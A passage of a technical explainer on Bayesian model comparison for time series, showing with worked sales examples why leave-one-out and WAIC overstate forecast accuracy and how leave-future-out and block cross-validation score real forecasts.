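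They recommend stacking, which gives the law a weight of 1 here because it predicts every observation better. It does so however many successes there are, and Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) ask in *Rejoinder* whether two white swans should be enough to establish that all swans are white. Their other example has 10 successes in 20 trials and three models, which restrict the probability of success to below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 0.75. If the models' prior probabilities are proportional to the widths of these ranges, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99. Stacking gives it a weight of zero, because an equal mixture of the two extreme models gives each left-out result a probability of 0.498, compared with 0.479 for the middle model.

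The mixture's advantage totals only 0.8 nats over 20 trials, and both approaches give the next trial a 50% chance of success. Stacking forecasts well here, but its weights don't reliably indicate which range contains the true probability. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept that stacking may be valuable for prediction, but they are concerned with psychology, where models represent theories and researchers want to know how strongly the data support each one.

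The small lead under leave-one-out is informative for a forecaster. After 100 successes, the rival gives the next one a probability of 0.990, so if the law is true, using the rival lowers the log score by about 0.01 nats on that trial. If the real probability of success is instead 0.999, a run of 100 successes would still occur 90% of the time, and both leave-one-out and the evidence would then favour the law. But the law gives failure a probability of zero, so its log score becomes minus infinity at the first failure. Vehtari and colleagues make the same point about records that are too uniform to represent the future: leave-one-out assumes that new data will resemble the old, so it cannot account for failures when the record contains none.

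Two other commentaries, summarised in the rejoinder, suggest changing the question. Shiffrin and Chandramouli compare ranges of parameter values that do not overlap, and for these leave-one-out does settle on the right model as data accumulate. Navarro objects that a single failure in a long record makes the evidence entirely favour the uniform prior over the law, even though the law was closer to the truth. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that one black swan does refute the law, and that anyone who means "almost all swans are white" should include that as a third model, with a prior concentrated near 1. This is good advice for forecasters too, because such a model can give success a high probability without ruling out failure.

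Outside psychology, *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2023) argues that evidence ratios are inadequate for finding the best approximation when none of the candidate models is true. It recommends cross-validation instead, preferably leave-one-out.

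## Why sequential data mislead leave-one-out and WAIC

When leave-one-out removes week 20 from a year of weekly sales, it predicts that week from weeks 1 to 19 and 21 to 52. A forecaster at the end of week 19 would have only the earlier weeks. Leave-one-out therefore tests how well a model interpolates, although forecasting requires extrapolation. Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, compare leave-one-out to filling in missing values. They add that the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is not sharp, since a forecast one step ahead is closer to interpolation than a forecast two steps ahead.

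A leave-one-out score can differ from the score of real forecasts for several reasons:

- Later sales help to reveal the missing value itself, because neighbouring weeks are alike.
- Later sales help to estimate the parameters.
- Forecasts made early in the record had fewer data behind them.
- The process may change after the record ends.

### What the following week reveals

Suppose that weekly sales, measured from their long-run mean, follow a first-order autoregression:

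$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathrm{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Suppose also that we know $\phi$ and $\sigma$, so that later data cannot help to estimate them. A forecaster who knows last week's sales predicts $\phi y_{t-1}$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Leave-one-out also uses the following week, whose sales depend on $y_t$. Multiplying the two densities that contain $y_t$ gives

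$$p(y_t\mid y_{-t})\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y_t-\phi y_{t-1})^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(y_{t+1}-\phi y_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The coefficient of $y_t^2$ in the exponent is $-(1+\phi^2)/2\sigma^2$, so this is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2/(1+\phi^2)$. Its mean is $\phi(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1})/(1+\phi^2)$. Once we know both neighbours, weeks further away add no information about $y_t$.

A correct normal forecast with variance $v$ has an expected log score of $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)-\tfrac12$. For each week with a neighbour on both sides, leave-one-out therefore scores higher than a real forecast by

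$$\tfrac12\log(1+\phi^2).$$

The gap per week is 0.11 nats at $\phi=0.5$ and 0.30 nats at $\phi=0.9$. At $\phi=0.9$, it adds up to about 15 nats over the 50 interior weeks of a year's record. More data would not reduce the gap per week.

Noise in the observations makes the neighbours less informative. Suppose that the bakery has an underlying level of demand $f_t$, which changes each week by a random step with variance 1, and that sales equal this level plus noise with variance 1:

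$$f_t=f_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad y_t=f_t+e_t.$$

Let $P$ be the variance of this week's level given all past sales. Observing this week's sales reduces the variance to $P/(P+1)$, and the step to the next week adds 1. As the record grows, $P$ converges to the solution of $P=P/(P+1)+1$, which is $P=1.618$. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives a forecast variance of 2.618 for next week's sales.

For a week in the middle of the record, later sales provide a second estimate of the level, as precise as the one from earlier sales. Combining the two estimates halves the variance of the level to 0.809, so the leave-one-out variance of sales is 1.809. The gap in expected log score is $\tfrac12\log(2.618/1.809)$, or 0.18 nats per week.

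### Some models gain more than others

This gain doesn't cancel when models are compared, because a model that treats the weeks as independent gains nothing from knowing a week's neighbours. If sales follow the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, the independent model forecasts every week with variance $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$. The autoregression leads it by 0.83 nats per week in real forecasts and by 1.13 under leave-one-out.

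Leave-one-out can also hide a difference in how well two models forecast. Suppose sales follow a random walk that rises by 1 each week on average, with random steps of variance 1. One model includes this drift and the other omits it. For a missing week, the drift raises the prediction from the week before by 1 and lowers the prediction from the week after by 1. These cancel, so both models predict the average of the neighbours. If both use the correct step variance, they tie on every interior week under leave-one-out, although the model with drift forecasts better by 0.5 nats per week.

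In practice the model without drift would estimate its own step variance, and would get about 2 because it treats the steady rise as part of the random steps. The model with drift then leads by 0.35 nats per week in real forecasts and by 0.10 under leave-one-out. This fits Vehtari's guess in the forum thread *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models* that leave-one-out ranks models in the same order as forecasts of the future, but shows smaller differences when the models differ in how they describe change over time. The differences are not always smaller, since leave-one-out exaggerated the autoregression's lead over the model with independent weeks.

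### Removing a factor is not removing an observation

Many programs that report a leave-one-out score for an autoregression do not compute the interpolation described above. They start from the likelihood as a product of one-step forecasts:

$$p(y\mid\theta)=p(y_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=2}^{n}p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},\theta).$$

The natural entry for week $t$ in the table of log densities is then $\log p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},\theta^s)$. *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized … models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2018) gives this pointwise likelihood for a first-order autoregression. If PSIS weights each draw by the inverse of this density, it removes only that factor from the posterior. The sales of week $t$ remain in the next factor, $p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t,\theta)$, as a predictor.

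The result estimates

$$\int p(y_t\mid y_{t-1},\theta)\,p_{(-t)}(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad p_{(-t)}(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{s\ne t}p(y_s\mid y_{s-1},\theta),$$

where $s=1$ stands for the factor $p(y_1\mid\theta)$. For given parameters, this is an ordinary forecast from the week before. Later sales affect it only through the parameters. With $\phi$ and $\sigma$ known, it equals the true one-step forecast density, and the gain of 0.30 nats disappears.

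To leave out the observation itself, we need its density given all the others, earlier and later:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{-t},\theta)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{\int p(y\mid\theta)\,dy_t}.$$

Bürkner and colleagues give a fast formula for models in which the whole series has a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The missing value then has variance and mean

$$\frac{1}{[\Sigma^{-1}]_{tt}},\qquad y_t-\frac{[\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)]_t}{[\Sigma^{-1}]_{tt}}.$$

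One matrix inversion per posterior draw is enough for all the observations. For the autoregression, the interior diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are $(1+\phi^2)/\sigma^2$, which confirms the variance derived above. There is also a version for the Student-t distribution.

They tested the formula on a spatial model of crime in 49 neighbourhoods of Columbus, Ohio. PSIS gave an elpd of −186.9 and exact refitting gave −188.1. One neighbourhood with a high k-hat caused the difference, and without it both totals were −173.0.

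Exact refitting also needs some care, because deleting week 20 from the file and closing the gap would make the program treat week 21 as if it directly followed week 19. The general solution in the same paper is to keep week 20 in the model as a missing value and estimate it along with the parameters. This can be difficult. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, notes that many forecasting methods step through a series in order and have difficulty with missing values.

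Removing only an observation's likelihood factor better serves a forecaster who wants to know how well an autoregression predicts next week, even though the result is not really a leave-one-out score. Comparing that result with a score from another model whose program removed the observation itself can mislead.

### When the model has latent states

This happens easily in the model with an underlying level of demand. Software that uses MCMC usually simulates the levels $f_t$ together with the parameters and saves $\log p(y_t\mid f_t^s)$, the conditional likelihood familiar from hierarchical models. Each week's sales then appear in only one factor. Removing that factor removes the observation completely, so the same PSIS function that gave a one-step forecast for the autoregression now gives an interpolation.

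One can also write this model without the levels, as a product of one-step forecast densities. The two forms give identical forecasts but different leave-one-out scores. With known variances, removing factors gives −1.90 nats per week without the levels and −1.72 with them, a difference of about 18 nats over 100 weeks in favour of the form with levels. An autoregression that predicts equally well would be at a similar disadvantage against the form with levels.

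Vehtari traces much of the confusion to the latent values: sales are conditionally independent given the levels, but not once we average over them.

For WAIC, conditioning on the levels creates a further problem. The table gives average log scores per week in a long series, when sales have a noise variance of 1 and the level changes by steps of variance 1 or 10:

| | Step variance 1 | Step variance 10 |
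|---|---|---|
| A second reading of the same week | −1.60 | −1.73 |
| WAIC, conditional on the levels | −1.64 | −1.76 |
| Exact leave-one-out | −1.72 | −2.35 |
| Next week, from past sales only | −1.90 | −2.66 |
| Tail shape $k$ of the leave-one-out weights | 0.45 | 0.85 |

WAIC stays close to the score for predicting a second, independent reading of sales in a week already observed, which forecasters don't need to do. When the level moves quickly, most of the information about a week's level comes from that week's own sales, and WAIC corrects too little for using them. Its score is then 0.90 nats per week higher than the forecasting score. Two thirds of this gap arises because WAIC fails to approximate leave-one-out, and the rest because leave-one-out measures interpolation rather than forecasting.

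The eight schools example had the same problem when the schools' results were far apart, because each latent value had only one observation. The PSIS diagnostic does flag the problem here, since the tail shape (k-hat) of 0.85 is above the limit of 0.7. Integrating out the levels, as Bürkner and colleagues recommend for such models, would bring the estimate for the fast-moving series to −2.35, the correct leave-one-out score. K-hat cannot detect the remaining 0.31 nats, because they are not a computational error.

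### Parameters estimated from later data

Later observations also improve the parameter estimates, even when the weeks are independent. Take the original bakery model, with a constant unknown mean and a flat prior. A forecast of week $t$ from the earlier weeks has variance $t/(t-1)$, so not knowing the mean costs $\tfrac12\log\frac{t}{t-1}$ nats on average. From week 5 to week 52, these costs add up to

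$$\tfrac12\log\frac{52}{4}=1.28.$$

Leave-one-out predicts each of these 48 weeks from 51 other weeks, losing 0.47 nats in total. It therefore scores 0.8 nats higher than the forecasts the bakery could have made at the time.

This is an error if the goal is to measure how well the model would have done over the past year, which leave-one-out overstates. But the bakery's next forecast will use all 52 weeks, so a fit to 51 weeks is a better guide to it than a fit to four. If the process is stable, how well the parameters are estimated depends on the number of observations, not on whether they came before or after the week being predicted.

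The order of the data matters when the process changes. Suppose a competitor opens after week 26 and mean sales fall from 12 to 10. An analyst looking back at the year fits a separate mean for each period. Leave-one-out then predicts week 27 from the 25 later weeks, with an expected score of −1.44. A forecaster at the end of week 26 who did not expect the competitor would have predicted sales of around 12, with an expected score of −3.36. The model with two means describes the past year well, but its leave-one-out score does not measure how well it would predict sales after another change.

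According to Aki Vehtari, leave-one-out needs no model for future predictor values because it treats the observed values as a sample of them. This is often reasonable for predictors such as customers' ages or household incomes, but it cannot be right for time, because every future date lies outside the observed range. Extrapolating far beyond the data requires an explicit assumption about the future.

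Liu and Rue argue that, for dependent data, cross-validation should generally be treated as a measurement of predictive performance, not as an estimate of an expected score. In a time series, each left-out value comes from a different conditional distribution, so the average of their scores need not estimate any single expectation. This objection is strongest for series whose behaviour changes. In a long stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the scores for values away from its ends do share an expectation, which is the expected score for interpolation.

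### What AIC and DIC assume about the residuals

For an autoregression, AIC uses the joint likelihood of all the data, which is a product of one-step forecast densities, so it does not gain from the following week's value. The same is true of DIC if the analyst integrates out any latent states. With the levels left in, DIC has much the same problem as WAIC, and in the example above it gives −1.64 nats per week for the slow-moving series and −1.84 for the fast-moving one.

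Another weakness of both criteria is that their derivations assume, according to Gelman and colleagues, that the residuals are independent given the point estimate. Dependence in the data is a problem only if the model omits it, because the residuals are close to independent when the model describes it.

Suppose that sales follow an autoregression, but the forecaster fits only a constant mean and treats the weeks as independent. Neighbouring weeks partly repeat one another, so the average of a long record is less precise than the model implies. Its variance is larger by a factor of

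$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

The correction needed to estimate the score on a new, independent stretch of sales grows by the same factor. It is 3 at $\phi=0.5$ and 19 at $\phi=0.9$, but AIC and DIC subtract only 1, and the corrections in WAIC and leave-one-out also come to about 1 in a long record. All four criteria are therefore too optimistic, and more so for a model with many such parameters.

Forecasting several steps ahead can cause the same difficulty even in a sensible model. If we forecast sales four weeks ahead every week, successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, so their errors are correlated. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, finds that AIC and leave-one-out are biased estimates of the squared error of multi-step forecasts. For one-step forecasts, the correction is a multiple of the number of parameters, but for multi-step forecasts it depends on the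 long-run variance of the forecast model, which includes the correlations between errors at different times.

### Does the choice of model change?

These calculations show that both the scores and the differences between models are biased. There is less evidence that leave-one-out selects a different model than a comparison of real forecasts would.

The closest case comes from simulations by Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*. In the simulated series, each value depended on the previous two and on two outside predictors. Both candidate models used only one previous value. The better one also included one of the outside predictors, and the worse one included neither. The researchers fitted both models to 500 simulated data sets at each of several strengths of dependence, and compared them by ten-fold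 cross-validation with contiguous blocks.

Scoring the left-out values one at a time favoured the worse model more often as the dependence grew. Scoring each block by its joint density largely avoided this. In a simpler version of the problem, holding the autoregressive coefficients fixed made it possible to calculate the expected scores exactly. Under the strongest dependence, even the true expected pointwise score almost always favoured the worse model, so estimating it more accurately would not have helped.

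Pointwise scores don't measure how likely outcomes are jointly. Suppose that sales in two successive weeks have a correlation of 0.9. Each week gets the same pointwise score whether both are one standard deviation above their mean or one is above and the other equally far below. The joint log density is 9.5 nats lower in the second case, because such a swing is very unlikely.

However, Cooper and colleagues define the better model as the one that gives a whole new series the higher joint density, so their experiment does not compare leave-one-out with forecasting. Pointwise scores that used only past data also had trouble. The errors depended on how hard the choice was, too. When the outside predictor's effect was four times as large, cross-validation chose correctly except under the strongest dependence. Cooper and colleagues still accept leave-one-out as a first pass when the dependence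 is not very strong and the result is clear.

### When the ordinary criteria are still defensible

The ordinary criteria are suitable when the task is interpolation. Aki Vehtari gives the example of restoring recorded music, where scratches have destroyed short passages and the sound on both sides is available. Vehtari also considers a historical question, whether more or fewer babies than usual were born on certain special days in a past period. This question requires no forecast, so predicting a left-out day from the rest of the record is a sensible test of whether a model has learned the relevant pattern.

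Leave-one-out is also reasonable for the part of a model that does not concern time, $p(y_t\mid f_t)$. A forecaster may want to know whether sales vary around the underlying level with normal or Student-t noise, or whether the noise is larger in holiday weeks. Vehtari considers leave-one-out valid for such questions, and it can often reveal faults in this part of the model before anyone examines the forecasts. This does not extend to how the level itself moves, as the example of the random walk with drift showed.

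Autoregressions are the main case in which the ordinary methods can be valid for forecasting. Gelman and colleagues allow regular cross-validation and information criteria for stationary Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the most recent values, provided the score is squared error or close to a quadratic function. They cite Akaike in support, along with a 1994 paper by Burman, Chow and Nolan that also proposed removing neighbouring observations along with the test point.

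Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, reach a similar conclusion for K-fold cross-validation, which they find valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. This does not conflict with the gap of 0.30 nats, because these models are fitted as regressions in which each row contains a week's sales and the sales of the preceding weeks. Removing a row amounts to removing a factor, so cross-validation scores forecasts from the past, and later data affect only the coefficients.

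The errors must be uncorrelated so that the coefficients carry no information about the error in the removed row. If the errors are correlated, the remaining rows contain some information about that error, which makes the score too good. Even with uncorrelated errors, a small bias can remain in short records because the removed week still appears as a predictor in later rows.

A model with too many lags usually meets the condition, while one with too few may not. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a set of Stata programs, therefore considers K-fold cross-validation usable for overfitted autoregressions that are not otherwise badly misspecified. This is useful because forecasters often use cross-validation to find out whether a model has too many lags. Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* documents a function that uses a Ljung-Box test to check the residuals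 for remaining correlation over time. If the test is significant, the model may be underfitting, and the documentation advises against using the cross-validated errors. A nonsignificant result is weaker evidence, especially in a short record, and cannot show that the process will stay the same.

A forecaster with many independent series can treat each series as one unit. In brain research, Vehtari notes, whether a model works for a new person's brain signals is often more interesting than whether it predicts the next moment of a signal already in the data. Leaving out one person's whole series tests this, and the order of observations within the series causes no difficulty if the model predicts them jointly. Sales from several shops are less likely to be independent, because holidays and weather affect all the shops at once. For dependent series, *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation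 for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) recommends using the joint likelihood of all the series at each point in time.

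## Scoring forecasts with past data only

Leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO) scores the forecasts a model would have made at the time from earlier observations alone. It fits the model to the data up to a given week, scores the forecast of what came next, then adds the new observation and repeats.

### Horizon, history and window

The procedure needs a horizon of $M$ steps and a minimum history of $L$ observations. Bürkner and colleagues define the score as

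$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{LFO}}=\sum_{i=L}^{n-M}\log p(y_{i+1},\ldots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\ldots,y_i).$$

With 52 weeks of sales, $L=10$ and $M=1$, this is a sum of scores for 42 one-week forecasts. A minimum history is needed because a model fitted to two or three weeks may not give a sensible forecast for the next.

For horizons beyond one step, the formula scores the joint density of the whole stretch. By the chain rule of probability, that joint score equals the sum of $M$ one-step scores, each made after the previous week's sales are known. Adding up the joint scores from every starting point therefore counts most of the one-step scores $M$ times, and reveals little about accuracy further ahead. Liu and Rue use a different definition, which scores only the observation $k$ steps ahead:

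$$\sum_{i=L}^{n-k}\log p(y_{i+k}\mid y_1,\ldots,y_i).$$

A bakery that orders flour four weeks in advance needs this second version. In the earlier example, the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ beat a model with independent weeks by 0.83 nats per one-week forecast. Its lead falls to 0.28 nats for four-week forecasts, because current sales are a weaker predictor of sales that far ahead.

Forecasters can also choose between training on an expanding window, which includes the whole past, and a rolling window, which includes only the most recent observations, such as the last eight weeks. Suppose again that a competitor opens after week 26 and mean sales fall from 12 to 10, while the model assumes a constant mean. For week 40, the expanding-window forecast is centred at about 11.3 and has an expected score of −2.30. The eight-week window contains only sales from after the opening, and its expected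 score is −1.48. Had no competitor opened, the expected scores would have been −1.43 for the expanding window and −1.48 for the eight-week window, so the short window lowers the score only slightly in this one-parameter model. It would lower the score more in a model with many parameters. The two windows evaluate different forecasting procedures, so it is sensible to score the one the forecaster will use.

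### Carrying the draws forward

Done exactly, leave-future-out needs a new simulation for every starting point. Bürkner and colleagues avoid most of these with PSIS, the smoothed reweighting that also approximates leave-one-out. Their algorithm uses an expanding window:

1. Fit the model to the first $L$ observations and score the first forecast exactly, by averaging its density over the posterior draws.
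2. Move forward by one observation. Weight each draw by the density it gave to everything that has arrived since the last fit. If that fit used $i^\star$ observations and there are now $i$, the weight is

$$r_i^s=\prod_{j=i^\star+1}^{i}p(y_j\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1},\theta^s).$$

3. Smooth the largest weights and estimate k-hat.
4. If k-hat is at most 0.7, use the weighted average density to score the next forecast.
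5. If k-hat is above 0.7, refit the model to all $i$ observations, score the forecast exactly, and start the weights afresh from this fit.
6. Repeat until the last forecast that the data can check.

For one-step forecasts, the densities used to score one week become the weights for the next. In the bakery example, three draws of the long-run mean from the fit to the first four weeks are 11.5, 12 and 12.5. If week five sells 13, its densities under the three draws are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.35, and the score is the logarithm of their average, −1.42. When these densities are used as weights for week six, the draw at 12.5 counts for 49% of the total and the draw at 11.5 for 18%. If week six sells 12.5, the logarithm of the weighted average density is −1.04. Without the weights, the score would have been −1.11, because the forecast would not have used the week-five data.

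The same method can run backwards, starting from a fit to the whole series and removing the latest observations one by one. The weights are one over the product of the removed observations' densities, as in leave-one-out. This works less well because the draws come from a narrower posterior than the target. For the bakery with a flat prior, removing $m$ of $n$ weeks gives weights with a tail shape of $k=m/n$, which reaches 0.7 when 70 of 100 weeks have been removed. Going forwards, the draws come from the wider distribution. If the noise is known, the weights are bounded, and the approximation becomes unreliable only when few draws lie where the updated posterior is concentrated.

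Running backwards also lets errors persist until the next refit. If the approximation goes wrong when it removes one influential observation, the error carries over to earlier forecasts, because they exclude that observation too.

### How well the approximation works

Bürkner and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated series of 200 points with $L=25$. They used six models: a constant, a linear trend and a quadratic trend, each with and without a second-order autoregression. They forecast one and four steps ahead, set the k-hat threshold at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and ran 100 trials for each condition.

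The approximate scores were unbiased and close to the exact ones at all three thresholds, so lowering the threshold below 0.7 did not improve them. The model needed refitting at no more than 3% of the points, or about five times in 175 one-step forecasts. Running the approximation backwards with a threshold of 0.7 required refits at up to 9% of the points and could leave a small upward bias. A threshold of 0.6 removed the bias but required refits at up to 12% of the points.

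In every trial, the fitted model was the one that had generated the data, so the simulations do not show how often a badly wrong model needs refitting, or how often leave-future-out picks the better of two models.

Leave-one-out was too optimistic for every model except the constant one, and especially for those with a trend. A calculation for independent errors of known variance 1 shows why trends matter so much. A forecaster with $i$ observations has to extend the fitted trend beyond its end, where it is least certain, while leave-one-out mostly evaluates it in the middle:

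| Trend | Variance that the trend adds to the next forecast | Excess of leave-one-out over 175 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $1/i$ | 0.6 nats |
| Linear | about $4/i$ | 3.4 nats |
| Quadratic | about $9/i$ | 8.2 nats |

Even the constant model has a small excess, but it would be hard to detect because scores vary by several nats between data sets.

### Lake Huron and the Kyoto cherry blossoms

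The same paper applies the method to two real series. One is the water level of Lake Huron in each year from 1875 to 1972, modelled as a fourth-order autoregression with $L=20$. The other is the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, reconstructed from records that go back to the ninth century. For this series they fitted a smooth curve through time, a Gaussian process, with $L=100$. The one-step results are:

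| | Lake Huron | Cherry blossoms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-future-out | −93.48 | −2345.7 |
| Approximate leave-future-out | −93.62 | −2344.9 |
| Leave-one-out by PSIS | −88.9 | −2340.3 |
| Forecasts | 78 | 727 |
| Refits | 3 | 6 |

The approximation is within 1 nat in both cases, and leave-one-out is too high by 4.6 and 5.4 nats.

The paper does not report how much of this excess comes from the shorter histories behind the early forecasts, but the code in Stan's documentation gives a good indication for Lake Huron. The documentation repeats the analysis with newer software and reports −88.68 for leave-one-out and −92.31 for exact leave-future-out on the same 78 years, a gap of 3.6 nats. The code computes both scores from the same one-step densities, so leave-one-out removes only a factor of the likelihood, not the observation itself. The whole gap must therefore come from the parameter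 estimates, which use 97 years for leave-one-out and between 20 and 97 for leave-future-out.

In large samples, the shorter histories alone should cost about

$$\frac12\Big(\log\frac{98}{20}-\frac{78}{98}\Big)\approx0.4$$

nats per parameter. The model has six parameters, so this explains roughly 2.4 of the 3.6 nats. The remainder may reflect chance, the difficulty of estimating six parameters from 20 years, or the lake's gradual fall, which makes early years a poor guide to later ones.

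For the cherry blossoms, leave-one-out has a further advantage because the dates in later years help to place the curve in the missing year. The total excess is only 0.007 nats per forecast, because the dates vary a good deal from year to year and neighbouring years show only the slow trend.

Scores for longer horizons are harder to interpret. For predictions four years ahead at Lake Huron, Bürkner and colleagues report −411.41 for the exact score and −412.78 for the approximation. If these were true joint densities, the total would be about −360, by the chain rule applied to the one-step scores. The reported total is lower, apparently because the code predicts the later years of each four-year stretch from predicted values of the earlier ones. This also makes the scores noisier. In the newer run, the exact and approximate totals differ by 3.6 nats, although the k-hat values are the same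 as for one step.

### From one-step scores to the evidence

Setting $L=0$ means predicting even the first observation, from the prior alone. The one-step scores then add up to the logarithm of the evidence:

$$\log p(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}).$$

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces this use of the formula back at least to the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) called his approach prequential, short for "predictive sequential". It judges a statistical method by comparing its successive forecasts with the outcomes. Leave-one-out cross-validation also keeps each observation out of its own forecast, but it uses later observations as well as earlier ones, so week 20 helps to predict week 10. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial at the machine learning conference NIPS, describes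 this as an indirect way of scoring a model on its own training data, which one-step forecasts avoid.

With a minimum history, the sum starts later:

$$\sum_{t=L+1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})=\log p(y)-\log p(y_1,\ldots,y_L).$$

One-step leave-future-out is therefore the evidence without the first $L$ forecasts, and $L$ determines how much the prior affects the score. Suppose the bakery's prior for its long-run mean is centred near the truth, with a standard deviation of either 10 or 100. The wider prior lowers the score for the first week by about 2.3 nats. From week five onwards the two priors give practically the same forecasts, so with $L=4$ the difference disappears.

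Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show how this can reverse a ranking. They simulated 100 observations from a straight line with known noise, and compared a constant, a linear and a quadratic model. They varied the prior variance of the slope and the quadratic coefficient, then computed the evidence and a score that begins only after 10% of the data have served for training. They scaled the second score up to 100 observations:

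| Model | Evidence, prior variance 0.1 | Evidence, prior variance 10,000 | After training, variance 0.1 | After training, variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.8 | −158.8 | −153.8 | −153.8 |
| Linear (true) | −155.6 | −160.8 | −150.4 | −150.9 |
| Quadratic | −156.1 | −166.9 | −150.9 | −152.3 |

Under the wide prior, the constant model has higher evidence than the true model. Each tenfold increase in a coefficient's prior standard deviation lowers a model's log evidence by about 2.3 nats, so a vague enough prior can make any model with extra coefficients score below a simpler one. Once the models have been trained on ten observations, the linear model scores higher than the constant under both priors.

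Their data have no time order, so they average over many random choices of the training set. They prove that for such data the log evidence is the sum, over every $p$ from 1 to $n$, of the average score per observation when $p$ observations are left out. Leave-one-out is only the $p=1$ term. In the tenth of the terms with the largest $p$, predictions use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. As defaults, they suggest training on 10% or 50% of the data before scoring starts, or on ten observations per parameter if that is less than 10%.

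The choice of $L$ also determines how closely leave-future-out agrees with the evidence when the law that never fails is compared with a rival that has a uniform prior. After 100 successes, the law led the rival by 4.62 nats on the evidence and by 1.00 under leave-one-out. Under one-step leave-future-out its lead is $\log\frac{101}{L+1}$, which is 2.2 nats for $L=10$ and 0.7 for $L=50$. A long minimum history removes the early forecasts, which the rival based on little data. Whether those forecasts should count depends on the task. They matter to a firm that keeps launching products with no sales record, but hardly at all to one that will forecast a single long series.

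### Deleting neighbours instead of the whole future

Discarding all later data wastes information if only the observations nearest the test point reveal its value. Block methods remove only a stretch of data around the test point. Burman, Chow and Nolan's h-block cross-validation (1994) removes $h$ observations on each side of a single test point. Racine's hv-block version (2000) widens the test point to a block of $2v+1$ observations, which allows joint scoring. According to Aki Vehtari, using some later data in this way is acceptable if the series is stationary and its dependence is short-range.

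What such a score predicts depends on the model. For the first-order autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, $\sigma=1$ and known parameters, the forecast variances are:

| Neighbours deleted on each side | Variance with data on both sides | Steps ahead | Variance of a real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leave-one-out) | 0.55 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 2 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 3 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 4 | 3.00 |

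Deleting one neighbour on each side is about as hard as forecasting one step ahead, and the difficulty of deleting two is between that of forecasting one and two steps ahead. Liu and Rue found similar results in a simulation of 2,000 points with $\phi=0.9$ and a little measurement noise, where leave-one-out corresponded to forecasting about 0.4 steps ahead and deleting one neighbour on each side to roughly one step. They warn that this conversion holds only for that model. Block deletion and forecasting can also differ when their variances are equal. In the earlier random walk with drift, data on both sides cancel the drift however many neighbours one removes, so block deletion would still not favour the model that includes it.

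Liu and Rue's method, leave-group-out, automatically chooses which observations to delete. It applies to latent Gaussian models, in which each observation depends on a hidden predictor that is a sum of effects with a joint normal prior. Many models with trends, seasons and regional effects have this form. For each test point, the method finds the observations whose hidden predictors correlate most strongly with the test point's, deletes them along with the test point, and scores only the test point. The user sets only the number of distinct correlation levels to remove. In a simple time series, one level gives leave-one-out. Liu and Rue suggest three levels, which also deletes two neighbours on each side.

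The method needs no refits, because it subtracts the deleted group from a normal approximation of the posterior. In a test with ten classes of ten observations, the results were very close to those from a simulation of 100 million iterations.

A larger example uses 127,224 monthly counts of dengue fever from 558 regions of Brazil. All candidate models had seasonal and regional effects but differed in their climate and social variables. Models that combined drought with access to water supply scored best under leave-one-out and DIC, while models that combined drought with urbanisation scored best under leave-group-out. The margins were 0.0002 nats per observation under leave-one-out and 0.0005 under leave-group-out, or roughly 25 and 64 nats over the whole data set.

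Liu and Rue prefer the second choice because seasonal and regional effects can fill in a missing month by themselves, which hides the value of the other variables. That is plausible, but they did not test the models on future years. Most of the deleted groups contained nearby months from the same place and year, so the score measures how well a model fills a longer gap in the record. A health ministry planning for next year still needs leave-future-out cross-validation. Liu and Rue recommend using the same groups for all the models in a comparison, since otherwise each model would be scored on a different task.

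### Measuring forecasts and choosing models

Leave-future-out matches the forecaster's task, but in Cooper and colleagues' simulations of autoregressions it chose the worse model substantially more often than methods that also used later data. They attribute this to its smaller training sets. For hv-block cross-validation, the error rate fell and then rose as either the test block or the gap around it grew. Test blocks have to be long enough to show how the series moves, but larger blocks and gaps leave less data for fitting. Cooper and colleagues regard leave-future-out as the extreme case, because it discards every later observation, and doubt that this is often the best compromise.

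When the dependence is strong or pointwise scores give no clear result, they recommend scoring whole blocks by their joint density, even if the task is to forecast one step ahead. Vehtari agrees in the March 2026 version of the FAQ. He expects K-fold cross-validation with joint scores to vary less than leave-future-out, and therefore to select time-series models better. PSIS usually fails when whole blocks are left out, so the model has to be refitted for each block, but ten contiguous blocks need only ten refits.

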